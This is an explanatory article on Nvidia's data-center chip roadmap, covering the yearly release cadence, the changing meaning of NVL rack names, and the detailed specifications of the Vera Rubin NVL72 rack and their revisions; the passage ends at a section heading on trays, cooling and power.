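# Nvidia's Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman chips and the yearly release schedule

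## What is on Nvidia's roadmap?

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the processors other companies use to train and run AI models. Its main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built to draw images. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue from data centers in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to its results.

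The roadmap is Nvidia's public plan for its data-center chips and gives a release year for each generation. Nvidia presents it as a slide, most often at GTC, its large conference each March. Blackwell Ultra came out in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026. As of December 2026, the plan runs to 2028, with Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* traces the current style of roadmap to October 2023, when Nvidia included yearly updates in a financial presentation. Nvidia added the names Vera and Rubin in June 2024 and extended the plan to 2028 in March 2025.

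Nvidia names its chips after scientists, and it named two of them after the American astronomer Vera Rubin. Vera is the central processor (CPU), which runs general software and keeps the GPUs supplied with work, and Rubin is the GPU. The previous CPU is Grace. Product codes use the chips' initials. B300 is the Blackwell Ultra GPU, GB300 is the system that pairs it with Grace, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* lists VR200 for Vera Rubin and VR300 for its successor.

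### From die to cluster

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The lithography machine that prints the circuits can expose at most 858 square millimeters at once, according to The Next Platform, and this reticle limit caps the size of a die. Nvidia's GPU dies are already about that large, so the company adds silicon by placing several dies side by side.

A GPU package fits in one socket and contains one or more dies, with memory next to them. Rubin has two dies per package, and Rubin Ultra will have four. "GPU" normally means the whole package, but Nvidia has at times used the word for a single die, which has made its product names confusing.

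GPU packages sit on a tray, a drawer of electronics that also carries CPUs and network cards. Trays slide into a rack, a cabinet roughly the height of a person. Nvidia's current rack design, Oberon, holds 72 GPU packages and, in the Vera Rubin version, 36 Vera CPUs. Its next design, Kyber, holds 144 GPU packages. Kyber's trays, called blades, stand on edge and plug into a midplane, a circuit board in the middle of the rack that replaces thousands of copper cables.

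A cluster is many racks on one network. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a template Nvidia sells for a small cluster, with 40 racks of five types. GPU racks do the main work of training and running models. The other four types hold CPUs, storage, network switches, and the LPU, a separate inference chip that Nvidia licensed from the startup Groq.

Processors this fast can easily sit idle while they wait for data from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the problem by stacking memory dies vertically and putting the stacks in the same package as the processor, where the connection can be short and very wide. The Next Platform lists a Rubin package with 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the current generation, and Rubin Ultra with about a terabyte of the next generation, HBM4E, in sixteen stacks.

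NVLink is Nvidia's high-speed link between GPUs. Large AI models do not fit in one package, so engineers split them over many, and the pieces have to exchange results constantly. NVLink also lets GPUs access one another's memory, so a group of them, called an NVLink domain, can work as one machine. The Next Platform notes that the official limit was eight GPUs with Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Blackwell raised it to 72, a full rack. Vera Rubin uses the sixth generation of NVLink, which carries 3,600 gigabytes per second for each GPU, twice the rate of the fifth.

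Scale-up means enlarging the NVLink domain. Scale-out means joining separate domains over an ordinary data-center network, which is slower per GPU but can connect many more GPUs. Nvidia's product page for the Vera Rubin rack lists NVLink 6 for scale-up, and InfiniBand and Ethernet for scale-out.

Performance figures also depend on the number format. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits and FP4 in 4, which allows only 16 possible values. Using fewer bits lowers precision but lets the same chip do more operations per second. Nvidia's headline figures are mostly in FP4, including 50 petaflops for a Rubin package and 15 for Blackwell Ultra. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The choice of format can change a figure severalfold. In March 2025, Nvidia listed its Rubin Ultra rack at 15 exaflops in FP4 and 5 in FP8.

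### The plan, year by year

The table combines the roadmap that Nvidia showed in March 2026 with the news since then. "GPUs" in the rack column are packages.

| Year | Generation | Processors | Memory | NVLink | Rack | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra | Blackwell Ultra GPU (2 dies), Grace CPU | HBM3E | 5 | Oberon, 72 GPUs | Shipping |
| 2026 | Vera Rubin | Rubin GPU (2 dies), Vera CPU | HBM4 | 6 | Oberon, 72 GPUs | Shipping |
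| 2027 | Rubin Ultra | Rubin Ultra GPU (4 dies), Vera CPU | HBM4E | 7 | Oberon, 72 GPUs; Kyber, 144 GPUs | Announced for the second half of 2027; Kyber reported late, which Nvidia disputes |
| 2028 | Feynman | Feynman GPU (stacked dies), Rosa CPU | Custom HBM | 8 | Kyber, 144 GPUs | Announced |

Nvidia releases a new GPU architecture about every two years and an improved version of the existing one in the year between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). Rubin Ultra improves on Rubin roughly as Blackwell Ultra improved on Blackwell, but the step is larger because the number of dies in the package doubles.

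Each row also covers more than two chips. Tom's Hardware counts seven in the 2026 platform: Vera, Rubin, the NVLink switch, an Ethernet switch, a network card, a chip that handles storage and network traffic, and the LP30, the first Groq LPU to come out under Nvidia. Updated LPUs, the LP35 and LP40, are due with Rubin Ultra and Feynman.

The products in the top two rows are already generating revenue. Sales of the GB300 system had overtaken those of its predecessor by Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, according to a summary by VectorShift. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. "Shipping" is a stronger status than "full production", a phrase Nvidia often uses, which means only that factories are making the chips and customers may still wait months for them.

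The lower two rows of the table are only plans. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia kept Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028 on its November 2026 earnings call. The doubt in the table is about the Kyber rack. In July, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) covered a report of a delay from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reported Nvidia's denial.

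Nvidia dates its roadmap by calendar year but its financial guidance by fiscal year, which runs almost a year ahead. The quarter that ended in October 2026, for example, was the third of fiscal 2027.

### How Nvidia counts GPUs

The number in a name like NVL72 is Nvidia's count of GPUs in one NVLink domain. Nvidia has twice changed what it counts, and the names NVL144 and NVL576 now refer to different machines than they did at first.

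Nvidia named the Blackwell NVL72 rack for its 72 packages, each of which contains two dies, for a total of 144. At GTC in March 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said that "Blackwell was named wrong", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. From Rubin onward, the number would count dies instead. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reports that Huang apologized on stage for the switch. Nvidia therefore announced the first Rubin rack as Vera Rubin NVL144, although it still had 72 packages.

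Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages, and it now sells the same rack as Vera Rubin NVL72. The performance figures fit this reading, because HotHardware gave 3.6 exaflops for the NVL144 of 2025, which equals 72 packages at 50 petaflops each.

Nvidia has used the name NVL576 for two different Rubin Ultra systems. In March 2025 it meant a single Kyber rack of 144 packages with four dies each, for a total of 576 dies. Nvidia wrote at the time that Kyber would house "576 NVIDIA Rubin Ultra GPUs by 2027", counting each die as a GPU. A year later, the Kyber rack was called NVL144, and NVL576 meant a group of eight Oberon racks with 72 Rubin Ultra packages each, for a total of 576 packages. The new NVL576 therefore has four times as much silicon as the old one.

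Kyber's layout also changed between the two conferences, but the renaming does not reflect a change in the number of GPUs. According to *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), the 2025 prototype had four compartments of 18 blades with two GPUs on each blade, while the 2026 version has two compartments of 18 blades with four GPUs on each blade. Both versions have 144 GPU packages.

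| Name | Generation | When Nvidia used it | Racks | Packages | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra | From 2024 | 1 Oberon | 72 | 144 |
| NVL144 | Vera Rubin | 2025 | 1 Oberon | 72 | 144 |
| NVL72 | Vera Rubin | 2026 | 1 Oberon | 72 | 144 |
| NVL576 | Rubin Ultra | 2025 | 1 Kyber | 144 | 576 |
| NVL144 | Rubin Ultra | 2026 | 1 Kyber | 144 | 576 |
| NVL576 | Rubin Ultra | 2026 | 8 Oberon | 576 | 2,304 |
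| NVL1152 | Feynman | 2026 | 8 Kyber | 1,152 | Not announced |

The two largest systems use optical links to extend NVLink across multiple racks. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has built a working 576-GPU prototype, Polyphe, from older Blackwell hardware. But Patel and colleagues expect the Rubin Ultra version to appear only in small numbers, for testing. That would leave NVL72 and NVL144 as the relevant systems for most buyers in 2027.

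The date of a source usually shows whether it counts dies or packages. Articles from 2025 about Rubin or Rubin Ultra probably count dies, and those from the March 2026 conference or later count packages. Confusing the two can make a calculation wrong by a factor of four, because "NVL144" can refer to a rack with 3.6 exaflops of FP4 performance (Vera Rubin, under its 2025 name) or to one with 14.4 exaflops (Rubin Ultra, at 100 petaflops for each of 144 packages).

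Nvidia uses the prefix ETL instead of NVL for racks whose chips communicate over Ethernet or Groq's own links. An ETL256 rack holds either 256 Vera CPUs or 256 Groq chips, and no GPUs.

### Who plans by the roadmap

Nvidia kept its roadmap mostly to itself for a few years before 2021, according to The Next Platform. Chip companies usually have good reason to do this, because competitors can read their plans and customers who know about next year's chip may put off buying this year's. The Next Platform attributes Nvidia's later openness to the size of the AI build-out, which requires money, land, power, cooling and computers to arrive at about the same time.

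Server makers use Nvidia's roadmap most directly. They build finished machines from Nvidia's parts, and a new rack design requires new enclosures, cooling and power equipment that someone has to design and test before the chips arrive in quantity. For example, a company that builds Oberon racks cannot simply fit them with Rubin Ultra blades designed for Kyber racks.

Even cloud companies as large as Google and Microsoft have to plan purchases of this size well in advance, according to HotHardware. A company planning a data center in 2026 for 2028 needs to know whether it will hold racks of 72 GPUs or 144, because the floor loading, pipes and network cabling depend on this.

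Power per rack is the key figure for people who plan electricity supply. In March 2025, Huang said the Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra would draw 600 kilowatts. At that rate, a hall with 12 megawatts available for computing can power 20 racks, even if it has floor space for more. New substations and grid connections can take years, longer than the gap between chip generations, so planners often have to commit before the hardware exists.

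Suppliers and investors use the roadmap to judge the size of the orders behind it. Huang told the March 2026 conference to expect at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027, according to Nvidia (2026). Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November. Kerravala adds that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

Forecasters of AI progress want to use the roadmap to estimate how much computing power will exist in a given year. The basic method is to multiply the number of packages in use by the operations each performs per second. The roadmap helps with the second factor, provided that the forecaster keeps to one number format and does not mistake dies for packages, which would throw the estimate off by a factor of two for Rubin and four for Rubin Ultra. The roadmap does not include production volumes, so forecasters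 have to derive them mainly from estimates of how many chips and memory stacks Nvidia's suppliers can make.

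## Why did Nvidia move to a new data-center GPU every year?

Nvidia had promised its largest customers a new data-center GPU about every two years, but the gaps between the four generations before Blackwell varied. According to launch dates that The Next Platform collected in October 2023, Volta followed Pascal after 13 months, in May 2017. Ampere came three years later, and Hopper came 22 months after that, in March 2022. The Next Platform called the yearly plan "a kind of return to form", because new models had often come less than two years apart.

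The plan first appeared in an investor presentation, on a slide headed "from two-year rhythm to one-year rhythm", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Roadmap Hints At An Annual GPU Architecture Release Cadence*. The slide showed two successors to the H100, the main Hopper GPU, in 2024, the H200 and the B100, followed in 2025 by a chip with the placeholder name X100. CRN's *Nvidia AI Chip Releases Move To ‘One-Year Rhythm’ With H100 Successors* notes that Nvidia put its InfiniBand and Ethernet products on the same yearly schedule. In May 2024, two months after unveiling Blackwell, Huang told analysts that "after Blackwell, there's another chip, and we are on a one-year rhythm", CIO Dive reported.

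By March 2026, Huang was describing the schedule as "Every single year, brand new architecture" (Nvidia keynote transcript, 2026). That is an overstatement, because every second release improves an existing architecture. The H200 was a Hopper chip, and the 2025 entry on the slide, which looked like a new architecture, turned out to be Blackwell GPUs, as The Next Platform later noted.

### Competition, power and money

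In late 2023, AMD was about to launch the MI300X, a GPU with more memory and memory bandwidth than Nvidia's H100. The Next Platform judged Nvidia's H200 to be a stopgap meant to draw attention away from the MI300X. The threat from AMD in 2023 was that one chip. AMD's yearly release schedule cannot have prompted Nvidia's, because AMD announced it in June 2024, eight months after Nvidia's slide.

The large cloud companies are a less direct threat, because they are also Nvidia's best customers. Huang said in March 2026 that the top five accounted for 60% of the business. Google, Amazon and others design their own AI chips, which have to beat whatever Nvidia is selling by the time they are finished. Yearly releases make that harder. Nvidia came close to giving this as its reason in November 2025, when management told analysts that its yearly cadence and performance lead would make Nvidia "the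 superior choice" for AI infrastructure, a market it expected to reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year by 2030 (Rev, *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*). Nvidia has also hedged by offering NVLink Fusion, which since May 2025 has let customers connect chips of their own design to Nvidia's systems.

One problem with competition as the whole explanation is that Nvidia could not make nearly enough chips in 2023, and a faster schedule does not by itself produce more of them. The Next Platform argued at the time that the release schedule matters less than volume when demand is three to five times supply. Buyers were taking almost anything that could run AI models, including Intel's Gaudi 2, which belonged to a product line that Intel was about to end. In the same article, The Next Platform suspected that the new roadmap helped to hide a delay to Blackwell, because the 2024 and 2025 chips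 were so close together on the slide.

In 2026, Nvidia explained the yearly schedule mostly by the limited supply of electricity. A data center with a one-gigawatt grid connection cannot easily get a second gigawatt, so its owner can produce more only by getting more out of each watt. Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt site, excluding computers, at about $40 billion spread over 15 years. That cost gives the owner good reason to want the most productive chips available.

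Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, made the related argument about cost in a talk that Andy730 published in Chinese as *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*. Buck's claim is that better performance in each generation lowers the cost of AI output more than cheaper GPUs or cheaper networks do. The output is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The cost of a token is roughly:

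cost per token = yearly cost of the site ÷ tokens produced per year

If GPUs make up half of the yearly cost, a 20% discount on them lowers the cost per token by 10%. GPUs that cost the same but produce 20% more tokens from the same power lower it by about 17%. Doubling the output at the same price and power would halve the cost per token, which is as much as free GPUs would save.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the GPUs' share of the total cost, and the faster chip may cost more. If GPUs made up nearly all of the cost, halving their price would do almost as much as doubling their speed. Owners also replace chips more often than buildings, so the chips' share of the yearly cost is larger than a comparison with Huang's $40 billion might suggest. The argument also serves Nvidia's interest in not cutting prices. Nvidia (2025) reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter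 that ended in October 2025.

It also explains why customers want large improvements better than it explains why they want one every year, since two years of progress could arrive in a single step. The case for yearly releases is that data centers open all the time. If new designs came out every two years, a site that opened late in the cycle would fill its fixed power supply with a design almost two years old, and might keep it for many years. Buyers seem to care about this, since the GB300 overtook its predecessor in sales within months of its release, even though it was only a refresh.

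Customers' need to plan is a weaker explanation. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts in May 2025 that the yearly cadence and the roadmap to 2028 were "tightly aligned with the multiple year planning cycles of our customers", according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Long planning cycles are a good reason to publish dates years ahead, but not to release a new GPU every year. A company that has to design a building around the hardware would probably find fewer changes easier.

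Nvidia's revenue has grown under the new schedule, from $26 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2024 to $44 billion a year later and $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. But growth was fastest at the start, before Blackwell was on sale. Data-center revenue in the April 2024 quarter was up 427% from a year earlier, according to CIO Dive. The schedule's effect is also hard to isolate because chips were in short supply and Nvidia could sell nearly everything it made.

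Money more clearly explains how Nvidia could move to a yearly schedule than why it did. In May 2025, the company forecast quarterly revenue of $45 billion and operating expenses, which include its engineers' pay, of about $5.7 billion. With those finances, it can afford to develop several generations at once. Competition probably best explains why Nvidia announced the change when it did, and the power limit probably best explains why customers have accepted it.

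### How Nvidia releases something every year

The improved versions in the schedule are easier to release than the new architectures. Blackwell Ultra has 50% more HBM and FP4 performance than the first Blackwell GPU, but the GB300 system that uses it kept the GB200's architecture, physical footprint, and electrical and mechanical specifications. Kress called it a "drop-in design", meaning that cloud companies could keep the systems and production lines they had set up for the GB200. Nvidia began sending samples to the largest cloud companies in May 2025 and expected to ship production units later that quarter.

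A new architecture takes much longer than a year to develop. Nvidia named Rubin publicly in June 2024, when design work must already have been under way, and Vera Rubin had its first quarter of sales in the autumn of 2026. Yearly releases are possible only because the projects overlap. In March 2026, Rubin was in production while Rubin Ultra was "taping out", meaning that engineers were sending the finished design to the factory. Feynman was at an earlier stage, with Nvidia's engineers and the team from Groq working together on its LPU. This schedule requires separate groups, since the people finishing one generation cannot also be starting the next.

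Nvidia also designs the GPU together with the CPU, switches, network cards and software, which Huang calls "extreme co-design". It does this because new manufacturing processes no longer improve performance enough by themselves. Huang estimates that the extra transistors in each new generation would give about one and a half times the performance. Further gains have to come from other changes, such as a smaller number format, a larger NVLink domain or better software. A faster GPU also helps little if the network cannot keep it supplied with data.

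Co-design requires every part to be ready at about the same time, so a late switch can hold back a finished GPU. In 2023, The Next Platform found that Nvidia's 800-gigabit network products were running about a year behind what it had been led to expect in 2020. Nvidia limits this risk by changing only some of the parts each year. Rubin Ultra, for example, keeps the Vera CPU and will use the 2026 Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches.

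Nvidia changes the rack design least often. Huang has described the move to 72-GPU racks with Blackwell as a "giant bet" that was hard for everyone involved, and Vera Rubin keeps the same Oberon design. This seems to have made deployment much faster. According to Kerravala, the big cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. Nvidia will also offer Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks, so customers who do not want to move to Kyber in 2027 can wait.

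Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and Kress became interim chief executive, as Grantham-Philips reported in *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). The board reinstated Huang on November 23, according to Nvidia. The roadmap did not change in those eleven days, which fits Kerravala's view that the yearly schedule depends on thousands of engineers and a supply chain planned years ahead.

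### Do the older chips lose their value?

Companies depreciate GPUs, which means they spread the price over the years they expect to use them instead of counting it all as a cost in the year of purchase. The number of years they assume has a large effect on reported profits, even though the cash spent is the same. A company that spends $60 billion on GPUs records a cost of $10 billion a year if it assumes a life of six years, and $20 billion a year if it assumes three.

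Critics say that a chip cannot be worth much after six years if a better one comes out every year. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were overstating their profits by assuming too long a useful life for chips with a product cycle of two to three years. Amazon, however, shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the faster pace of AI development.

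Nvidia replies that old chips still earn money. It released the A100, its main Ampere GPU, in 2020. Buck says that the hourly price of renting one has risen over time, and that Google's cloud still offers Volta GPUs, which are almost ten years old. In November 2025, Nvidia's management described its installed base, including Ampere, as "fully utilized". Nvidia also keeps improving the software that runs on old hardware. Kress said that these updates had made Hopper four times faster at running AI models over two years.

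If the A100 claim is right, it counts against the idea that these chips become worthless after two or three years. But it comes from the seller and describes prices during a shortage. Huang said in the same speech that Ampere prices were rising and that "you couldn't find a GPU if you tried". People who cannot get a new chip will pay more for an old one. The assumption of a six-year life would face a harder test if supply caught up with demand, which has not happened since the yearly schedule began.

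Nvidia's two arguments are also in tension. If power is the limit, and each generation produces several times as many tokens per megawatt, then an old GPU uses electricity that could produce far more tokens in a new one. An owner with a full site should eventually remove working A100s. Both arguments can hold for now because new GPUs are scarce and many older halls cannot take the new racks. Vera Rubin racks are entirely liquid-cooled, for example, so a building designed for air-cooled servers needs new pipes and pumps first. As those limits ease, the power argument would become a reason to depreciate GPUs over fewer years.

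Yearly releases might also lead customers to delay purchases while they wait for the next chip. Huang addressed this worry on the May 2024 earnings call, in remarks reproduced in a forum post, *Nvidia FY 2025 Q1 Results out*. He said that a company only 5% through its build-out should build as fast as it can, because most of its purchases are still to come and will include the newer chips anyway. He also said that time is valuable because the first company to reach the next level of AI gets to announce a breakthrough, while the second announces something 0.3% better. This fits how AI companies have behaved so far. But the argument is about companies early in their build-out, and Huang said that one 95% done would "feel very differently".

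### Strain on suppliers and customers

A new product is hardest to make at the start, when suppliers are still learning which steps go wrong. On a yearly schedule, they return to that stage soon after solving the last product's production problems. They also have to make two generations at once. Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia's suppliers would build Vera Rubin racks alongside GB300 racks, and that the supply chain could produce thousands of systems a week. Output takes time to reach that level. In December, Buck put Vera Rubin shipments at more than 1,000 racks a month, according to 陈 (2026), in *黄仁勋缺席华盛顿GTC，英伟达高管力推“14天建成数据中心”*.

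The Next Platform wrote in 2023 that a yearly pace made sense but would be "very hard to maintain without some slippage". Nvidia limits the risk of delays mainly by reusing parts and racks. This helps least in 2027, when the Kyber rack and a GPU package with twice as many dies are both due.

Customers have a similar problem, because a cloud company has to qualify each new type of rack before renting it out. This means testing that the hardware, cooling, network and software work together reliably. The shorter start-up time for Vera Rubin suggests that qualification gets easier when the rack stays the same. Nvidia also wants to move more of the testing into the factory. Its DSX POD is a data center in containers, with Vera Rubin systems that the manufacturer has already installed and tested. Buck says a customer could have one running 14 days after delivery, compared with about six months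 for conventional construction. Foxconn is to build the first ones in Houston, with a launch planned for early 2027, so no customer has yet confirmed the 14-day figure.

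## What is inside a Vera Rubin rack?

Nvidia builds the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack from superchips, boards that each carry two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU. Each of the rack's 18 compute trays holds two superchips, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine more trays hold the NVLink switches.

Many published figures for the rack are out of date because Nvidia revised its specifications in October 2026. Nvidia's product page now lists lower memory and NVLink speeds than the company promised at the rack's launch in January.

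### The Rubin GPU

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Rubin's two reticle-sized GPU dies on its 3-nanometer process. Together they have 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware. The package also holds 288 gigabytes of HBM4 memory in eight 36-gigabyte stacks. SemiAnalysis describes two smaller dies, one for NVLink and one for the connection to the CPU. If each memory stack counts as one chip, the package has twelve, which matches the number per GPU in Nvidia's table.

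Nvidia gives two FP4 figures for Rubin: 50 petaflops for inference, which means running a finished model, and 35 for training. The training figure is "dense", meaning that the chip carries out every multiplication. It follows from the hardware that SemiAnalysis describes. Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of circuits that do the arithmetic. Each can do 32,768 FP4 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 2.38 billion cycles per second. A multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so:

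224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 billion ≈ 35 petaflops

The inference figure is "sparse", meaning that it counts work the chip skips. Many of the numbers inside a neural network are close to zero and barely affect the result. Rubin can skip them by keeping only two values out of each group of four, a more general form of a technique in earlier Nvidia chips. Skipping half of the multiplications would in theory double the speed to 70 petaflops. Nvidia's figure is only 50, presumably because not all of the work gets faster.

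It is uncertain how often customers will get the higher figure. At Hot Chips, a processor conference held in August, Nvidia said that most models need no changes to use sparsity and that operators can turn it on with a software setting. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia showed benchmark scores with sparsity close to those without it. Nvidia also showed two nearly identical images, one made with sparsity and one without, which ServeTheHome called a single handpicked data point. With the setting off, Rubin is a 35-petaflop chip, and that dense figure is the right one for estimating training compute in any case.

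Rubin does 17.5 petaflops in FP8, half its dense FP4 rate, but only 4 petaflops in 16-bit formats, less than a quarter of its FP8 rate. The second drop is steeper because Nvidia widened the arithmetic circuits for FP4 and FP8 but left those for longer formats as they were in Blackwell. SemiAnalysis sees this as a bet that most training and inference will move to 8 bits or fewer.

HBM4 supplies each GPU with data at 19.2 terabytes per second. This speed matters most when a language model is writing its answer, because the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, though one reading can serve many users. Reading all 288 gigabytes of HBM4 takes 15 milliseconds, so the GPU can do it at most 67 times per second. At the 22 terabytes per second that Nvidia promised in January, the limit would have been 76 times per second.

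### The Vera CPU

Vera has 88 Olympus cores, which Nvidia designed itself, whereas Grace used cores designed by the British company Arm. Olympus cores can still run software written for Arm processors. Each core can work on two threads, or sequences of instructions, at once, which gives 176 threads per CPU.

Nvidia puts all 88 of Vera's cores on one large die. Many server CPUs spread their cores over several smaller dies, which are cheaper to make because a defect ruins less silicon. But data takes longer to pass between dies, so a program's speed can depend on which cores it uses. A single die avoids this. The two GPUs account for 24 of the 30 chips that Nvidia counts on a superchip. The other six suggest that Vera's package also has some small dies around the large one, probably for memory and for input and output.

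Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory also found in phones and laptops. Each CPU can have up to 1.5 terabytes of it, more than twice the HBM of the two GPUs next to it. LPDDR5X is much slower than HBM. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* gives its bandwidth in Vera as 1.2 terabytes per second, a sixteenth of what a single Rubin GPU gets from its HBM.

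The CPU and its GPUs exchange data over NVLink-C2C, a short-range version of NVLink that carries 1.8 terabytes per second. This link lets the GPUs use the CPU's memory as overflow space for data they need less often. Nvidia counts CPU and GPU memory together as "fast memory", which makes a rack's total look much larger than the 20.7 terabytes its GPUs can read at full speed.

### NVLink, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-4

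In the shipping version of NVLink 6, each Rubin GPU can exchange 3 terabytes per second with the rest of the rack, about 67% more than with NVLink 5. Nvidia had planned 3.6 terabytes per second, which would have been twice the speed of NVLink 5, and still gave that figure at Hot Chips.

GPUs that share a model often wait for each other's results, so delay matters as well as bandwidth. In Blackwell, the sending GPU updates a flag in memory when it has finished sending data, and the receiving GPU keeps checking the flag. Rubin instead counts the pieces of data as they are written, which shortens the wait. The NVLink switches also do some of the arithmetic, so the GPUs exchange less data.

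Data going to other racks travels through ConnectX-9 network cards. Nvidia lists 0.45 terabytes per second of network bandwidth for each GPU, counting both directions. NVLink is nearly seven times as fast, so engineers try to put the GPUs that communicate most in the same rack.

Writers often confuse terabytes with terabits when describing these links. A byte is eight bits, so 0.45 terabytes per second is 3.6 terabits per second. Readers can easily mistake that for the original NVLink target of 3.6 terabytes per second, which is eight times as much.

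BlueField-4 is a data processing unit, a chip that handles storage and network traffic, and it combines CPU cores with a ConnectX-9. Nvidia also builds separate storage racks around it. These racks store the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a language model keeps from text it has already processed. Without the cache, the model would have to process a long conversation again at each turn. According to Nvidia (2026), the storage racks can raise inference output up to fivefold, but the gain must depend heavily on how often users return to old conversations.

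### Rack totals

Most of the rack's specifications are those of one GPU multiplied by 72, or those of one CPU multiplied by 36.

| | Rubin GPU | Superchip | NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, inference (sparse) | 50 petaflops | 100 petaflops | 3.6 exaflops |
| FP4, training (dense) | 35 petaflops | 70 petaflops | 2.52 exaflops |
| FP8, training (dense) | 17.5 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 1.26 exaflops |
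| 16-bit (dense) | 4 petaflops | 8 petaflops | 0.288 exaflops |
| HBM4 | 288 GB | 576 GB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 38.5 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| NVLink 6 | 3 TB/s | 6 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Network, both directions | 0.45 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s |
| CPU cores | – | 88 | 3,168 |
| CPU memory | – | Up to 1.5 TB | Up to 54 TB |

Nvidia has rounded some of these numbers. For example, 72 times 19.2 is 1,382, which the company lists as 1,400. The compute figures are peak rates, and no real program keeps every circuit busy all the time.

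The rack has 1,296 chips by Nvidia's count, with each memory stack again counting as one. The superchips account for 1,080 of these. The other 216 are mainly NVLink switches, network chips and data processing units.

### What changed between the announcement and the product

Nvidia first gave detailed specifications for the rack in March 2025, under the name NVL144. It has since changed the data speeds but kept the number of GPU packages and the headline FP4 figure.

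| | March 2025 | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | NVL144 | NVL72 | NVL72 |
| FP4, inference | 3.6 exaflops | 3.6 exaflops | 3.6 exaflops |
| FP8, training | 1.2 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops |
| HBM4 per GPU | 288 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM4 bandwidth per GPU | 13 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink, whole rack | About 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Network, whole rack | 28.8 TB/s | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s |

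Wccftech published a copy of Nvidia's table containing the early 2026 memory and NVLink figures. The 13 terabytes per second from 2025 must be the bandwidth of one GPU, because a full rack at that speed would have had less bandwidth than a single Rubin has now. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* mistakenly gave it as the bandwidth of the whole platform.

Rubin's memory bandwidth is 13% below the target from January 2026 but 48% above the one from March 2025. Nvidia raised the target between those dates by asking memory makers for HBM4 faster than the industry standard specified. Before the rack shipped, SemiAnalysis predicted that the suppliers would struggle to meet this request and that the first units would reach about 20 terabytes per second. NVLink is 17% below its target, which did not rise.

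*Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that Nvidia made the October change without announcing it. Nvidia then told Wccftech that the earlier numbers had been preliminary targets and that the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) covers that statement, in which Nvidia also said that independent testers had measured Vera Rubin at the production speeds all along. If so, their results need no correction, but Nvidia's own projections still may, such as the claim on its product page that Vera Rubin can train some models with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell.

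An earlier Nvidia figure pointed to the lower memory speed. At Hot Chips in August, the company gave a total memory bandwidth of 800 petabytes per second for a 100-megawatt data center. It now says such a data center would have 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to 20 terabytes per second for each GPU. At 22 terabytes per second, the total would have been 880 petabytes per second.

Memory bandwidth was cut more sharply in the HGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller server with eight Rubin GPUs, where the total fell by 26%, from 176 to 130 terabytes per second, or about 16 per GPU. TecStudio also reports that FP4 training performance fell from 280 to 270 petaflops and FP8 from 140 to 130. Those figures must also be totals for the eight-GPU server, since 280 is eight times the 35 petaflops per GPU that Nvidia still lists for the NVL72. A Rubin GPU's specifications can therefore differ depending on the system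 it is installed in.

### Trays, cooling and power

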